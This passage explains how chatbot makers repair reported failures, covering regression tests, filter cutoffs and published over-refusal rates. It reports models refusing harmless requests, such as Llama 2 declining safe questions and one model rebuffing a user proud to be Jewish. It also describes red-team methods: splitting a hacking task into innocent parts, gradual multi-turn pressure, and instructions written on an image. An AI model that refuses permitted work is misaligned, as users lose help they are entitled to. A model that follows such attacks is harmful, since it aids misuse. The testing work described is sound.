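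This matters to businesses that build on a model, because they write their own system prompts. In long conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84 per cent of the time with no system prompt and 100 per cent of the time with the one from claude.ai. If the furniture shop wrote only "be cheeky and helpful" as its system prompt, its chatbot would lack Anthropic's safety instructions. Anthropic ran these tests without some of the safeguards it applies to live products, so the gap in live products may be smaller.

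### Why the next wording may still work

Training on a reported failure makes the bad reply less likely in that conversation and in others the model treats as similar, but the developer doesn't control exactly which ones those are. If every training example concerns a sofa that arrived late, the model may stop mocking customers about late sofas but still mock one whose lamp arrived broken. Röttger and colleagues suspect that the same process causes needless refusals. If "killing" appears mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, the model may learn to react to the word itself and refuse to explain how to kill time at an airport.

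A repair made in one language can also fail in another, though some carry over well. Microsoft did the later training of its Phi-3.5 models, including safety training, only in English, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks transferred "surprisingly well" to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Those three languages have a lot of text online, and the team says that languages with less need more study. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that most collections of attack prompts are in English and that the harms chosen for a collection shape the protections built from it. Developers are therefore less likely to repair failures that the collection leaves out.

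A fix that works on the first message can fail later in a conversation. Anthropic's policy specialists read transcripts in which a simulated user gradually pushed Claude towards harm. They found that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and that it was slightly more likely than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user described the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic says these patterns were not pervasive.

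The shop can measure how narrow its repair is by testing reworded versions of the reported conversation. Suppose it reruns the original 200 times and sees no insults, then runs 200 reworded versions and sees nine. The repair stopped the insults in the original conversation without fixing the underlying fault, and the shop would have closed the case if it had tested only the original.

### Rerunning old failures

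Chatbot developers have adopted regression testing, the software engineering practice of keeping tests for bugs already fixed and running them again before each release. OpenAI retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then ran new rounds of attacks with its latest automated attackers. On a public page of safety results, OpenAI also describes a test set of jailbreak prompts that human red-teamers wrote.

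A company has to test a chatbot many times for each old failure. If an insult has returned and appears in 6 per cent of runs, the company needs about 50 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Testing 1,000 old failures this way produces 50,000 conversations, all of which people or software must judge. The company can reduce the work by using fewer runs for less serious failures.

If a developer trains a model on the reported conversation and later uses that conversation as a test, a good result may show only that the model has learned that one example. It is better to write, say, 40 variations, train on 20 and test on the other 20. Even those tests become less informative as engineers adjust the product to pass them. It therefore makes sense that OpenAI combines old jailbreaks, which detect a returning fault, with new attacks, which test for ways around the fix.

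The set should also include harmless requests, so that the company notices over-refusal. OpenAI's page has a measure for this called "not_overrefuse", which checks whether the model complied with a harmless request.

### What a stricter filter costs

Suppose the furniture shop receives 20,000 messages a month, of which 400 are abusive and 19,600 are legitimate. The legitimate ones include swearing at a broken drawer and complaints that repeat what a rude driver said. The shop's filter gives each message a score and blocks it above a cutoff. The shop considers lowering the cutoff, with these invented results:

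| | Current cutoff | Stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages blocked | 240 (60%) | 340 (85%) |
| Legitimate messages blocked | 98 (0.5%) | 588 (3%) |
| Legitimate share of everything blocked | 29% | 63% |

The stricter filter stops 100 more abusive messages but also blocks 490 more legitimate ones, about five for each additional abusive message stopped. The first row alone makes the change look like an improvement because it leaves out the legitimate messages.

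The tradeoff is worse if the aim is to prevent offensive replies, because the chatbot would have answered most abusive messages politely anyway. If it would have replied offensively to 1 in 20 of the extra 100, the stricter filter prevents five offensive replies and blocks 98 legitimate messages for each one. That may be worthwhile to prevent encouragement of suicide, but not to prevent a rude remark.

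The shop could reduce the harm from false alarms by sending flagged messages to a member of staff. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Fable 5, whose filters for hacking and biology pass a blocked request to an older model instead of refusing it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (2026) describes these filters as apparently "quite sensitive" and frustrating for users, but also quotes the company's early figure that more than 95 per cent of sessions never triggered the switch to the older model. By September, Anthropic had reduced false alarms in Fable 5.1, although it deliberately kept a wide safety margin that still blocked some harmless work.

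### Measured over-refusal

Röttger and colleagues built a test for over-refusal from 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38 per cent of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6 per cent. Without the prompt, full refusals fell to 14 per cent and partial refusals to 15.6 per cent. The model still didn't fully comply with any unsafe question, so on this test the prompt added many needless refusals and very little protection.

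The Mistral model had the opposite problem. Without a safety prompt, it fully refused under 1 per cent of the safe questions but fully complied with 64 per cent of the unsafe ones. The safety prompt cut full compliance with unsafe questions to 3.5 per cent and raised full refusals of safe questions to 9.6 per cent.

These models date from 2023, and the rates in Anthropic's September 2026 results are far lower. The company tested harmful and harmless requests on 16 sensitive subjects in seven languages, first without a system prompt and then with the one used on claude.ai.

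| Model | Safe response to harmful requests: no prompt | With claude.ai prompt | Harmless requests refused: no prompt | With claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

All four models became safer with the prompt but also refused more harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, the prompt prevented about 49 harmful replies per 1,000 harmful requests and caused about three refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. If harmless requests on these subjects outnumber harmful ones by more than about 14 to 1, the needless refusals it causes will outnumber the harmful replies it prevents. The prompt may still be worth using even then, since most refusals do less damage than most harmful replies.

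Anthropic wrote and graded these tests, and other developers' models do much worse on tests by outsiders. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examined 21 openly available models. On one collection of requests, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7 per cent of the harmless ones and complied with 11.7 per cent of the harmful ones. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8 per cent of the harmless requests and complied with 0.16 per cent of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

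That result shows that a model which refuses a lot isn't necessarily safe, and that good training can keep both harmful compliance and needless refusals low. It doesn't show that a company can tighten a particular filter without causing more needless refusals. Many of the models are also several years old, and the two language models that judged the replies agreed much more closely on needless refusals than on harmful compliance.

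The needless refusals were more common for some groups than for others. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A related model refused to answer a user who had written only that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, and its stated reason was avoiding discrimination. Airavata complied with 9 per cent of hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in the study. A company that fixes reported insults one group at a time could easily produce this pattern, with too much caution about groups that generate many reports and too little about the rest.

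The training method also matters. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares several methods. One caused few needless refusals but gave limited protection, while another gave strong protection but caused many more needless refusals. The paper's own method balanced protection and needless refusals better, though it still refused some harmless requests.

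### Do outside reports lead to repairs?

Developers sometimes act on reported failures, and two cases are documented well enough to measure the result. Röttger and colleagues published an early version of their findings about Llama 2's needless refusals, and they say its developers removed the system prompt in response to this and other criticism. The researchers also sent Mistral examples of its model's unsafe replies. Shortly afterwards, Mistral added a note that the model was intentionally unmoderated and created a safety prompt as an alternative.

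In both cases, the figures above come from the researchers' own tests of the old and new versions. Both changes helped, but neither fixed every failure. Llama 2 still refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers, and Mistral's model still fully complied with seven of the 200 unsafe questions. Both companies chose quick repairs, and part of Mistral's was documentation. The researchers could retest the models independently because anyone could download them and run them with either prompt. With a closed chatbot, an outsider usually can't go back to the old version.

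These two successes can't show how often reports succeed, because the researchers had the expertise to run a large test and a publication to draw attention to it. The changes to Tay, Bing and Grok followed public embarrassment, so they are weak evidence of what happens to private reports.

Bullwinkel and colleagues present five case studies from Microsoft's own red team, but they report a fix only for the security case. In that case, an outdated video component let attackers reach internal systems, and the product team updated and isolated it. Readers can't tell whether Microsoft fixed the other four problems, which involve a model that obeyed instructions written on a picture, a model that could help run scams, a chatbot's replies to distressed users, and gender bias in generated images. The researchers explain that content problems are harder because they often don't know how likely similar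 prompts are to cause the same harm, or why the first one did. This may be why they report no repairs, since it is difficult to say when such a fault is fixed.

A company may also reply that nothing needs fixing. Contractors from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get hacking help from Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed the requests in all 11. In ten of them, the testers had split a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts, and in four of those they eventually obtained a working attack with help from a weaker model. Readers can see Anthropic's reasons even if they disagree with its judgement. A member of the public who reports a slur would also benefit from an answer that gives reasons.

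A company could show whether reporting works by publishing how many content reports it receives, what share of them lead to a change, how long a change typically takes, and the failure rate before and after. Until then, the furniture-shop tester can repeat her own test. If the chatbot insulted her in 12 of 200 conversations before her report and 2 of 200 afterwards, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time, so she could reasonably say the chatbot had improved. She wouldn't know whether the shop had acted on her report or the model's developer had released a new version.
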